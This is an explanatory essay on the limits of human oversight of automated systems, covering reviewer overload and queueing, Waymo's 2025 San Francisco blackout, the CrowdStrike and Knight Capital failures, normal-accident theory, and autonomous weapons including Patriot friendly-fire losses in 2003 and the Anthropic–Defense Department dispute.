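Showing uncertainty may help people who only have to approve suggestions. Layton and colleagues proposed two changes to their program that were not part of their experiment. The program could warn pilots when a route came too close to a developing storm, or display the best route on each side so that pilots would have to compare them. Layton and colleagues cautioned that people might then consider only the routes on the screen and overlook a better one.

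The evidence is mixed on whether people should work out their own answer before seeing the computer's. Sketching made pilots think harder about the forecast, but one sketcher still chose the poor eastern route by planning one leg at a time instead of comparing whole routes. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder tested the idea in *Weasel* with 18 members of the US armed forces, who used a program to predict how an enemy might arrange its forces. In one scenario, the program left out plans in which the enemy defended every approach.

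The average quality of the users' answers didn't fall in that scenario, but some users repeated the omission. The paper reports three such users in one place and five in another, compared with one person who made the same mistake working by hand. Four of the five had made their own plans before seeing the program's. But about 12 of the 18 users worked in that order because the study's design was balanced, so four out of five is close to what we would expect by chance.

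Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than a single risky recommendation like the one in the flight-planning study. This is plausible because a user can add a missing option without rejecting anything the program suggested. In their study, the program also helped moderately experienced users perform almost as well as experts. Requiring these users to finish their own work before using it might prevent some errors, but would take up time in every ordinary case.

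Regular manual practice addresses the loss of skill. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or use a simulator if this was impractical. At one plant, operators switched to manual control at night when no managers were present. A simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to include general ways of diagnosing a problem as well as set responses.

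All these measures have drawbacks. People can check a computer's decisions in detail only if it makes them by a method and at a speed people can follow, even if another method would work better. Bainbridge also cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

### Where a human check cannot work

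A person needs enough time to correct a system. In Tempe, for example, the Uber car's alert came too late for the safety driver to use. Bainbridge wrote that if a failure develops within seconds and without warning, engineers need a reliable automatic response. If they can't build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they shouldn't build the process.

A person can also have too little time for slow decisions if there are many of them. Suppose the bank's clerk has to approve 960 blocks in an eight-hour day, which allows 30 seconds for each. If a proper check takes three minutes, she can do only 160, or one in six. She will have to approve the rest without a proper check, but the bank's records will show that a person approved every block.

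More time won't help a reviewer who has only the software's risk score. She needs information that could show the score is wrong, such as the customer's travel plans or a phone call to the customer. Pilots of the 737 MAX lacked even basic information before the Lion Air crash, because Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed.

A reviewer also needs the authority to overrule the system. If the clerk must justify to her manager every block she reverses but none that she approves, she will probably reverse very few, even when she has doubts. The bank can measure how well its check works by adding blocks it knows are wrong to her list and counting how many she reverses. It should add them sparingly because, as Bainbridge warned, people stop trusting a system that seems to fail too often.

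## How overload and identical copies turn a fault into a collapse

The bank's clerk is saturated because she has more blocks to approve than she can check. Delays become serious well before saturation, and a simple queueing model shows how fast they grow.

Suppose one clerk handles requests one at a time. They arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and she can handle μ an hour on average. Her utilisation, ρ = λ/μ, is the share of her time that she is busy. In the standard version of the model, where handling times also vary at random, the average number of requests waiting or in service is

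ρ/(1 − ρ)

That is 1 at 50 percent utilisation, 9 at 90 percent and 99 at 99 percent.

The formula holds because, over a long period, the number of requests rises from *n* to *n* + 1 as often as it falls back. The probability of having *n* + 1 requests is therefore ρ times the probability of having *n*. Ten requests are about a thousandth as likely as none at 50 percent utilisation, and about nine-tenths as likely at 99 percent.

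If a request takes a minute on average, then at 50 percent utilisation a customer spends an average of two minutes waiting and being served. That rises to ten minutes at 90 percent and 100 minutes at 99 percent. Raising utilisation from 90 to 99 percent therefore gets a tenth more work from the clerk but makes customers spend ten times as long. Above 100 percent, the average never stabilises, and the queue grows for as long as the overload lasts.

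A large team can run closer to full capacity before waits grow long, so a manager could not foresee an overload from the waiting times on an ordinary busy day. If 70 clerks share one queue of one-minute requests, the average wait is two or three seconds at 90 percent utilisation and a little over a minute at 99 percent. At 110 percent, seven more requests arrive each minute than the team can handle. After an hour about 420 are waiting, and a new one waits six minutes.

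Woods uses "decompensation" for a form of collapse in which disturbances cascade and a system runs out of responses before it has met the demands. Its responses come too late and may no longer fit the situation. Doctors use the same word when a failing heart can no longer keep up by working harder. The queue formula underestimates the problem in such cases because it leaves out new requests caused by waiting, as when helpline callers hang up after ten minutes and ring again.

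### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's account of the day, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. It also says that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, and that the resulting backlog delayed responses and added to congestion.

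Waymo at first refused to disclose how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret, and The Voice of San Francisco reports that a judge reprimanded the company. Waymo then told California's utilities commission that its cars had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, in which the car couldn't proceed without outside help. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars manually, in at least 63 cases according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

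SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but the figure in the filing is for stops, not cars. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the outage zone between noon and 11 p.m., so there were about two long stops per car. The fleet also crossed more than four dark signals for every long stop, so the rule for dark signals mostly worked and the weak point was the requests for help.

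At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said the cars coped with the early part of the blackout, but their requests overloaded the system as the outage continued into the evening. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 remote assistants are available at any given time for the whole fleet, which then had more than 2,500 cars. The assistants are in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

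Seventy people may be plenty on a normal day, because cars on different streets need help at different times. Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1 percent chance of asking for help in any given minute. The team receives about eight requests a minute and almost never more than 20. If dark traffic signals raise the chance to 20 percent for every car at once, the team receives about 160 a minute. If each request takes one minute, 70 people could easily handle the first load but less than half of the second. Waymo hasn't published how long a real request takes, so nobody outside the company can calculate how overloaded the team was.

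Another explanation is that the cars lost contact with the remote team. CBS News reported that this happened when the power cut disabled the 5G network, and a Waymo spokesperson blamed some delays on local connectivity in a local article reposted by LightSource. Waymo's later statements mainly blamed the backlog. The two explanations are compatible, since a poor connection makes each request take longer, which reduces the team's capacity just as demand rises.

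Stopped robotaxis also blocked each other, as Stanford CIS, a centre that studies internet law, noticed in images from that evening. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

The company's hotline for emergency services was also overloaded. City staff called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes the mayor's 5:46 p.m. text message to Waymo's co-chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine. The company suspended service about nine minutes later. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, cautions that the city's records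 can't fully show the effects on emergency services.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That is mostly right, although the cars' software also determined how often they asked for help. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks early on as a precaution and that they had worked in smaller outages. Woods also describes this pattern, in which an organisation keeps using a method after its own growth or changes in the world have made it unsuitable.

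He also describes groups that work at cross-purposes even though each pursues its own goals sensibly. Waymo didn't cancel trips in progress because its practice was to get passengers to their destinations, but the city needed the streets clear.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It later told the city that it had also given its hotline staff more training and begun ranking problems by urgency. At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood pressed the company to hire more people and make sure it could expand the team in an emergency. Reducing the number of requests per car would help a fleet of any size, whereas relying on more staff means expanding the team as the fleet grows. But the cars requested checks because some dark junctions are dangerous, and with fewer requests they will cross more of those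 junctions without a human check.

The changes also address a power cut, but the next surge may have another cause. Koopman wanted regulators to demand proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

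### Why spare copies may not help

A remote team can rely on cars needing help at different times only if the cars' problems are independent. Engineers also rely on independence when they add spare units to a system. If each of *n* units fails independently with probability *p*, all *n* fail together with probability *p*ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as *n* grows.

A common-mode failure is the failure of many units at once from one shared cause, such as identical software. If that cause occurs with probability *c* and disables every unit, the chance of losing them all is

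*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ

However many spares there are, this can't fall below *c*. The table uses *p* = 1/100 and *c* = 1/1,000.

| Number of units | Chance that all fail, independent faults only | Chance that all fail, with a shared flaw as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

The second unit is still well worth adding because it cuts the risk about tenfold. The third barely reduces the risk further, though it would appear to cut it a hundredfold if the shared flaw were left out of the calculation. If the flaw is certain to be triggered, even the second unit is useless, as happened when the UK air traffic backup received the same flight plan as the main system.

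In a fleet, each unit has its own job and none is a spare, so a shared flaw changes how failures are distributed over time. Suppose eight million computers each fail independently on one day in 10,000. About 800 fail every day, and technicians can plan for that. If all eight million instead fail together on one day in 10,000, each computer is as reliable as before and the average is still 800 failures a day, but the owners go about 27 years without trouble and then lose every computer at once. The same arithmetic applies to identical weapons, whose simultaneous failure analysts call "mass fratricide".

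### CrowdStrike, 2024

Something close to this happened on 19 July 2024, when an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than eight million Windows devices, a figure from Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. CrowdStrike's software, called a sensor, runs partly inside the core of Windows so that it can watch for attacks from the moment a computer starts. An error there can crash the whole machine. The update was one of the small files the company regularly sends to sensors to describe new kinds of suspicious behaviour.

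CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a definition file, which specified 21 values for one type of rule to compare, and the sensor, which supplied only 20. For months this had no effect, because every test and every earlier rule had a wildcard, meaning "accept anything", in the 21st position. The new update contained the first rule that required the sensor to check the 21st value. The sensor read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

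The company had reasons to trust the update. The rule type had passed a stress test in March, four earlier rules had worked normally, and this file had passed the validation program run on every file. But that program checked the file against the same mistaken definition, in which the sensor supplied 21 values.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. The withdrawal protected computers that hadn't yet received the file but didn't restart the ones that had crashed. On 29 July, ten days later, the company reported that about 99 percent of Windows sensors were back online.

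CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor itself in stages, first within the company, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) promised a similar staged release for the smaller files, which had previously gone out without one.

CrowdStrike gives no estimate of how many computers a staged release would have spared. If the first stage had covered 1 percent of the affected devices, and the company had halted the release when they crashed, about 80,000 would have failed instead of eight million. This fault was easy to catch because it appeared at the next routine notification from Windows and made computers drop offline. A file that damaged computers only at the end of the month could have passed through every stage by then. Staging also delays protection for the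 last customers to receive the update, which matters when attackers move quickly.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for roughly a tenth of trading in listed American shares, installed its software in stages but still lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US markets regulator, the SEC, described the loss in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

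Knight's order router split a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program, and nobody retested Power Peg without it.

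In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. They installed the code on a few servers at a time over successive days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The mistake didn't show up during the installation because the exchange's programme didn't start until 1 August.

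When the market opened that day, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending child orders. Knight made more than four million trades, totaling 397 million shares, from 212 customer orders.

From about 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled". These could have warned them, but Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them on arrival. Once trading began, nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it couldn't pass this information to the router.

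Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't linked to anything that could stop trading, and the monitoring tool neither displayed the limit nor raised an alarm. The tool also fell behind and became less accurate when volumes were high, which was when staff most needed it. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and its technicians looked for the fault while the orders continued. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and Power Peg then began running on those servers too.

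A rough model of the damage is

loss = loss per minute × minutes until someone stops the system

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million. The SEC order gives only totals, and the losses can't have grown that evenly, because the attempted repair spread the fault to more servers. Knight lost money so quickly because its trading was automated. A person typing a wrong order every five seconds would have placed 540 in 45 minutes, while Knight's router averaged nearly 1,500 trades a second.

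At that speed, people can do little by watching a screen. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. If those positions had built up evenly, they would have passed the existing $2 million limit in less than a second. An automatic stop linked to that limit could have acted almost at once, before anybody understood the fault. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

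Knight had had a smaller accident of the same general kind in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market. That cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders unchecked. The SEC criticised the firm for preventing only "the exact problem at hand".

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

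In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that certain systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare. He wrote the book after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open while an indicator led the operators to think it had closed.

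In a system with what Perrow called complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another quickly, with little slack and no easy way to pause. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so a timetable error can wait a few days to be fixed. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in fairly simple ways. Perrow thought nuclear plants had both properties, so small faults in them can combine before anyone understands them.

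Perrow thought more safety equipment doesn't necessarily help, because each device adds interactions. Complex interactions require people on the spot to use their own judgement, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow strict central rules without delay, and he thought no organisation could do both well. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons because their accidents could be catastrophic.

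Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to manage it anyway, which they called high-reliability organisations. They looked at American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the electricity company PG&E, well before the San Francisco fire. On a carrier, orders normally pass down the ranks, but during busy flight operations authority moves to whoever knows most about the immediate problem. Even a junior sailor who sees a danger can halt a landing. The researchers also found that people in these organisations trained constantly, checked each other's work and were rewarded for reporting their own mistakes.

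This research started with organisations that had good records, which is a weakness because others may have had the same habits and failed anyway. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tried a harder test by examining the American military's handling of nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental nuclear war, so the military seemed to support the high-reliability view. Sagan found a series of dangerous near misses, some during the Cuban missile crisis, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. He also found that organisations often hid or reinterpreted their errors, which made the errors hard to learn from.

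Perrow's theory has the opposite weakness of being difficult to refute. If a risky plant runs safely for 40 years, he can reply that the accident hasn't happened yet.

Knight Capital fits his description best. An unused function, a moved counter, a reused flag and a missed server were each harmless alone, and the technicians made things worse when they tried to fix the problem. CrowdStrike's error would have been a minor accident on one computer, but it became a disaster because millions of computers received the same file within 78 minutes. The San Francisco blackout hardly counts as an unforeseeable interaction, since Waymo had already planned for dark traffic signals and been through smaller outages.

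Supporters of the high-reliability view can point out that simple precautions would have prevented much of the harm. The SEC said that a second person checking the installation could have averted Knight's losses, and CrowdStrike has since added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list. But almost any accident looks preventable once investigators know which check was missing. Perrow claims that in such systems some combination will always remain unchecked, and three accidents can't show whether that is true. They also don't count against the research on high-reliability organisations, because nobody had identified Knight, CrowdStrike or Waymo as one.

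As with handovers, accident reports leave out the successes, so they can't be used to calculate an accident rate and test either theory. A proper test would compare accidents per year of operation in equally complex and tightly coupled organisations with and without the Berkeley practices. This might take decades because serious accidents are so rare.

The cases show that companies can loosen the coupling. CrowdStrike now pauses between stages of a release, and Waymo has tried to make its cars less dependent on an immediate answer from a remote worker. Knight could have set its router to stop automatically at a limit. A pause gives people time to use the judgement that the Berkeley researchers admired, but pauses are harder to arrange when speed is the reason for automating, as with a broker competing to fill orders.

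## Weapons that select their own targets

Nobody can undo a missile strike on the wrong aircraft, whereas Knight Capital could sell the shares it had bought by mistake. Some weapons also have to act within seconds, which leaves people little chance to intervene.

Scharre defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, finds and attacks targets on its own. People set the target criteria beforehand but don't pick the individual targets. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what a person has chosen or approved. The US Defense Department uses the term "unintended engagement" for a strike on people or objects that the operators didn't mean to hit. Such a strike might kill civilians or friendly troops, or escalate a crisis.

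### How much damage a fault can do

Scharre judges the risk of a weapon by how likely it is to fail and how much harm would follow. The harm depends partly on the weapon's inherent hazard, meaning what could happen if it did its job wrongly in a particular place. A robot that drops 2,000-pound bombs has a higher inherent hazard than one with a taser. The harm also depends on how long the fault lasts before someone can correct it.

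Damage potential is the harm that a failing weapon could do in that time. It is greater for a weapon that fires quickly, carries a lot of ammunition or can travel a long way. Roughly,

damage potential = harm per wrong strike × number of wrong strikes before the weapon stops

Scharre compares several weapons that home in on enemy radars. They could all have the same sensor and the same flaw, which would make them misidentify friendly or civilian equipment as an enemy radar. HARM, an American homing missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or suspected radar. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours and then crashes into the radar it finds. Scharre also imagines a reusable drone that carries several missiles and returns to base.

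Suppose there are no enemy radars in the area and the flawed sensor comes across wrong targets at random, once an hour on average. A weapon that searches for *t* hours and attacks whatever it finds has a probability of 1 − exp(−*t*) of making at least one wrong strike. Now suppose the drone carries six missiles and searches for 12 hours. In one version, a person has to approve each strike, rejects nine out of ten wrong targets, and ends the mission after the first mistaken strike.

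| Weapon | Search time | Average wrong strikes per mission |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile | 4.5 minutes | 0.07 |
| Loitering munition | 2.5 hours | 0.92 |
| Drone that needs approval for each strike | 12 hours | 0.70 |
| Drone that needs no approval | 12 hours | 5.97 |

The homing missile's true figure would be even lower, because it can detect targets only in a small area. If the person overseeing the drone approved every target without looking but ended the mission after the first mistake, the average would be about 1. Most of the improvement therefore comes from stopping the drone, and much less from checking its targets. This fits Scharre's view that a person can limit the damage from a failure even when she can't prevent it. It also means that she can help little if she doesn't find out about the first mistake.

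The weapons also differ in what their operators can decide. Someone launching a HARM can consider whether the particular radar it will attack is next to a hospital, while someone launching a Harpy can judge only the area as a whole. Because a drone comes back, a government might send it on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting has begun. If the drone is autonomous, it could start a war without a person deciding to.

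Scharre worries most about many identical weapons failing together. A flaw in one weapon's software is probably present in every copy. Fifty of the unsupervised drones in the example would make about 300 wrong strikes in a single mission. He argues that people rarely fail together like this, because different people in the same situation tend to reach different conclusions.

### The Patriot before 2003

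During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the three people in them. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army came to rely on Patriot's automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, says the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard could take large risks because it would fire only in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and its radar is more likely to confuse one object with another.

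Early studies by Hawley and others found Patriot's software too "brittle" for automatic use against aircraft, and when the system entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. But crews needed it against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. They used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army gained great confidence in it. In 1992 Hawley warned in a paper about the dangers of automated air defence. Twelve years later, a senior specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

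Patriot did well by most measures in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot crews had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's display marked the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen.

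The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the Patriot system mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. Patriot identifies hostile missiles partly by how they fly. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

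An IFF (identification friend or foe) system should have corrected the error. The battery sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit may not have been able to display. The aircraft could also have answered a simpler code, but the battery had not loaded that code. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider view of what was in the air.

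A person approved the launch, but the Ministry of Defence says the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time available at less than ten seconds, which would have left the crew far less time to question the display. Neither account explains the difference.

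*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)* reports that American investigators found the crew had followed the existing rules. The British inquiry agreed but listed those rules among the causes.

### The second loss

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

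On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries told them to ready their launchers so that they could fire if he decided to. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so as soon as a launcher was ready, it fired. Hawley says there was no ballistic missile and that radar interference had produced a false track. The Patriot missile, which searches for its target with its own sensor as it gets close, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

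An order to bring the launchers to "ready" would have been a sensible preparation in semi-automatic mode, but with the batteries in automatic mode and the launchers on standby as a precaution, it amounted to an order to fire. The officer either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different account, based on a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the F/A-18 itself for a missile, headquarters made the same mistake, and a second battery then concluded that the missile was coming towards it. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley led a later Army study of both losses and had access to people and documents that the newspaper lacked, but he was writing 14 years after the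 event. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

In both accounts, Patriot reported a missile where there was none, and people believed it. Agreement between two batteries is strong evidence if their errors are independent, but the second report adds almost nothing if the same interference or software misleads both. The crews needed to know which was the case, and nothing in either account suggests that they could tell.

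After the second loss, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Getting that approval often takes longer than a ballistic missile takes to arrive. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign, and Hawley notes that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to stop.

### A rare error and a crowded sky

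Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 percent, destroyed friendly aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. The two rates differ so much because most of the objects in the sky were friendly aircraft.

Suppose a system mistakes 1 in 20,500 friendly flights for a missile and correctly recognises every real missile. In a war with 41,000 friendly flights and nine enemy missiles, it will raise 11 alarms on average, two of them false. If the enemy fires 900 missiles instead, an average of only 2 in 902 alarms will be false. An operator can reasonably trust nearly every alarm in the second war, but about one in five is false in the first, even though the software is equally accurate in both.

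The Defense Science Board observed that Patriot's largely automatic procedures would be suited to a heavy missile attack but were poorly suited to a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The ratio of friends to enemies therefore partly limited Patriot's operating envelope, at least as its crews had learned to use it.

In tests before the war, Patriot had sometimes misclassified aircraft, according to Hawley (2007). The Army assumed that operators would catch these errors but never tested whether they could. Officers had also trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

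Hawley says that crews who have learned by rote are brittle in the same sense as the software. If hundreds of operators practise the same drills and learn never to question the display, they are likely to approve the same mistakes. This weakens Scharre's argument that human variety protects an army against mass failure.

The Army later improved matters somewhat by adding more oversight of launch decisions, telling crews that the system could be wrong and teaching them how to question its classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still not much longer and that crews moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar incidents kept happening in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script. A 2006 test produced conditions for friendly fire far too often, but the soldiers were poorly prepared, so it was hard to tell how much of the problem came from the new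 software.

### What war adds

Developers of driverless cars can collect data from millions of miles of ordinary driving before they remove the driver, but weapons designers have far less data from real use. Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the 2003 Iraq war, even though it was a major war. Even if all nine engagements succeeded, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 28 percent by the usual statistical standard.

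The next war may also be different. The Scuds that Iraq fired in 1991 broke up in flight. The missiles of 2003 were slower and stayed in one piece, which made them easier to deal with in some ways, but crews had to work with many friendly aircraft overhead. The Defense Science Board expected that in future wars Patriot would have to defend against aircraft and missiles at once. Designers who use records from one campaign to prepare for another are therefore likely to face a distribution shift.

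An opponent makes the problem worse by looking for conditions the weapon can't handle. Scharre points out that everybody at a nuclear plant is trying to run it safely, whereas a military system exists because somebody is trying to defeat it. Opponents can feed a weapon false information or exploit patterns they have observed in its behavior. Two opposing automated systems may also react to each other in ways that neither side could test, because each side keeps its system secret.

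An opponent who learns how to create unusual situations can reverse a comparison between a machine and a person. The hypothetical machine in the opening example made fewer errors than the person as long as unusual situations stayed below about 22 in 1,000. If an opponent makes half the situations unusual, the machine makes about 250 errors per 1,000 and the person 55. Peacetime trials could correctly show that the machine was better and still be a bad guide to which would do better in the war.

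An opponent will study people's habits and can trick them too, but people can sometimes use knowledge that nobody gave the machine. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real first strike would never involve so few and reported a malfunction. He was right, as the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. No opponent had tried to fool the system, however, and nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported the missiles as real. One case of good judgement also can't show how often other officers would have done the same.

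### Drones in recent wars

Recent wars offer plenty of evidence, but little that shows how well weapons select their own targets. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones and loitering munitions programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish whether these weapons had chosen targets on their own, or how often they chose correctly.

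In Ukraine, many drones can keep tracking a target after jamming cuts the operator's radio link. Usually a person picks the target first, so these drones work more like homing missiles than like the Harpy. In a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, Kateryna Bondar (2025) wrote that AI guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent.

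Guidance that survives jamming plausibly makes a large difference, because without it a jammed drone most often loses contact and crashes. But figures like these come mainly from the people who make and use the drones, not from trials that compare both kinds against the same targets and the same jamming. They are also only hit rates, so they don't measure what the drones that missed hit instead, or how a drone behaves when it meets a civilian vehicle that resembles a military one. Both would need measuring before anyone could use the figures to judge a drone that selects its own targets.

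### American policy and the UN talks

The Defense Department set American policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive doesn't ban them, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and realistic testing against opponents who adapt. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before troops use it, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in an urgent case.

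The directive exempts some defensive weapons from the senior review, including operator-supervised ones that protect staffed bases from sudden or massed attacks. Patriot in automatic mode, the kind of weapon involved in the best-documented failures of automated targeting, fits that description fairly well. Exempt weapons must still be tested.

Hawley is also sceptical of rules that depend on a human presence. For about 20 years, he writes, systems like Patriot had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined. Officials treated the requirement as met if somebody was sitting at the controls. They could treat "appropriate" judgement the same way unless the department specifies what an operator has to know and how long she needs to decide.

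Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They gave an expert group until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to work out elements of a possible agreement. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. The UN General Assembly needs only a majority, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for wider talks, but its resolutions aren't binding. Many governments want to ban autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully and restrict the rest, for instance by limiting how long they operate, over what area and against which targets. Russia and the United States have resisted a binding treaty.

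Limits on time and area would directly reduce a weapon's damage potential, even if its designers did not know what its flaw was. In the radar example, cutting the unsupervised drone's search from 12 hours to one would reduce its average number of wrong strikes from 5.97 to about 1.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In February 2026, reliability became part of a public dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The department wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

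Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to run them. He said the company had offered to work with the department on improving reliability, but the department had not accepted. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in developing autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement, but would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. When the talks failed, the department labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and the company challenged this in court.

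Amodei and Parnell disagreed about whether a supplier can put that limit in a contract or should leave it to the department and the law. They hardly disagreed about reliability. Amodei gave no error rate or test result, and Parnell didn't claim that Claude was good enough to choose targets.

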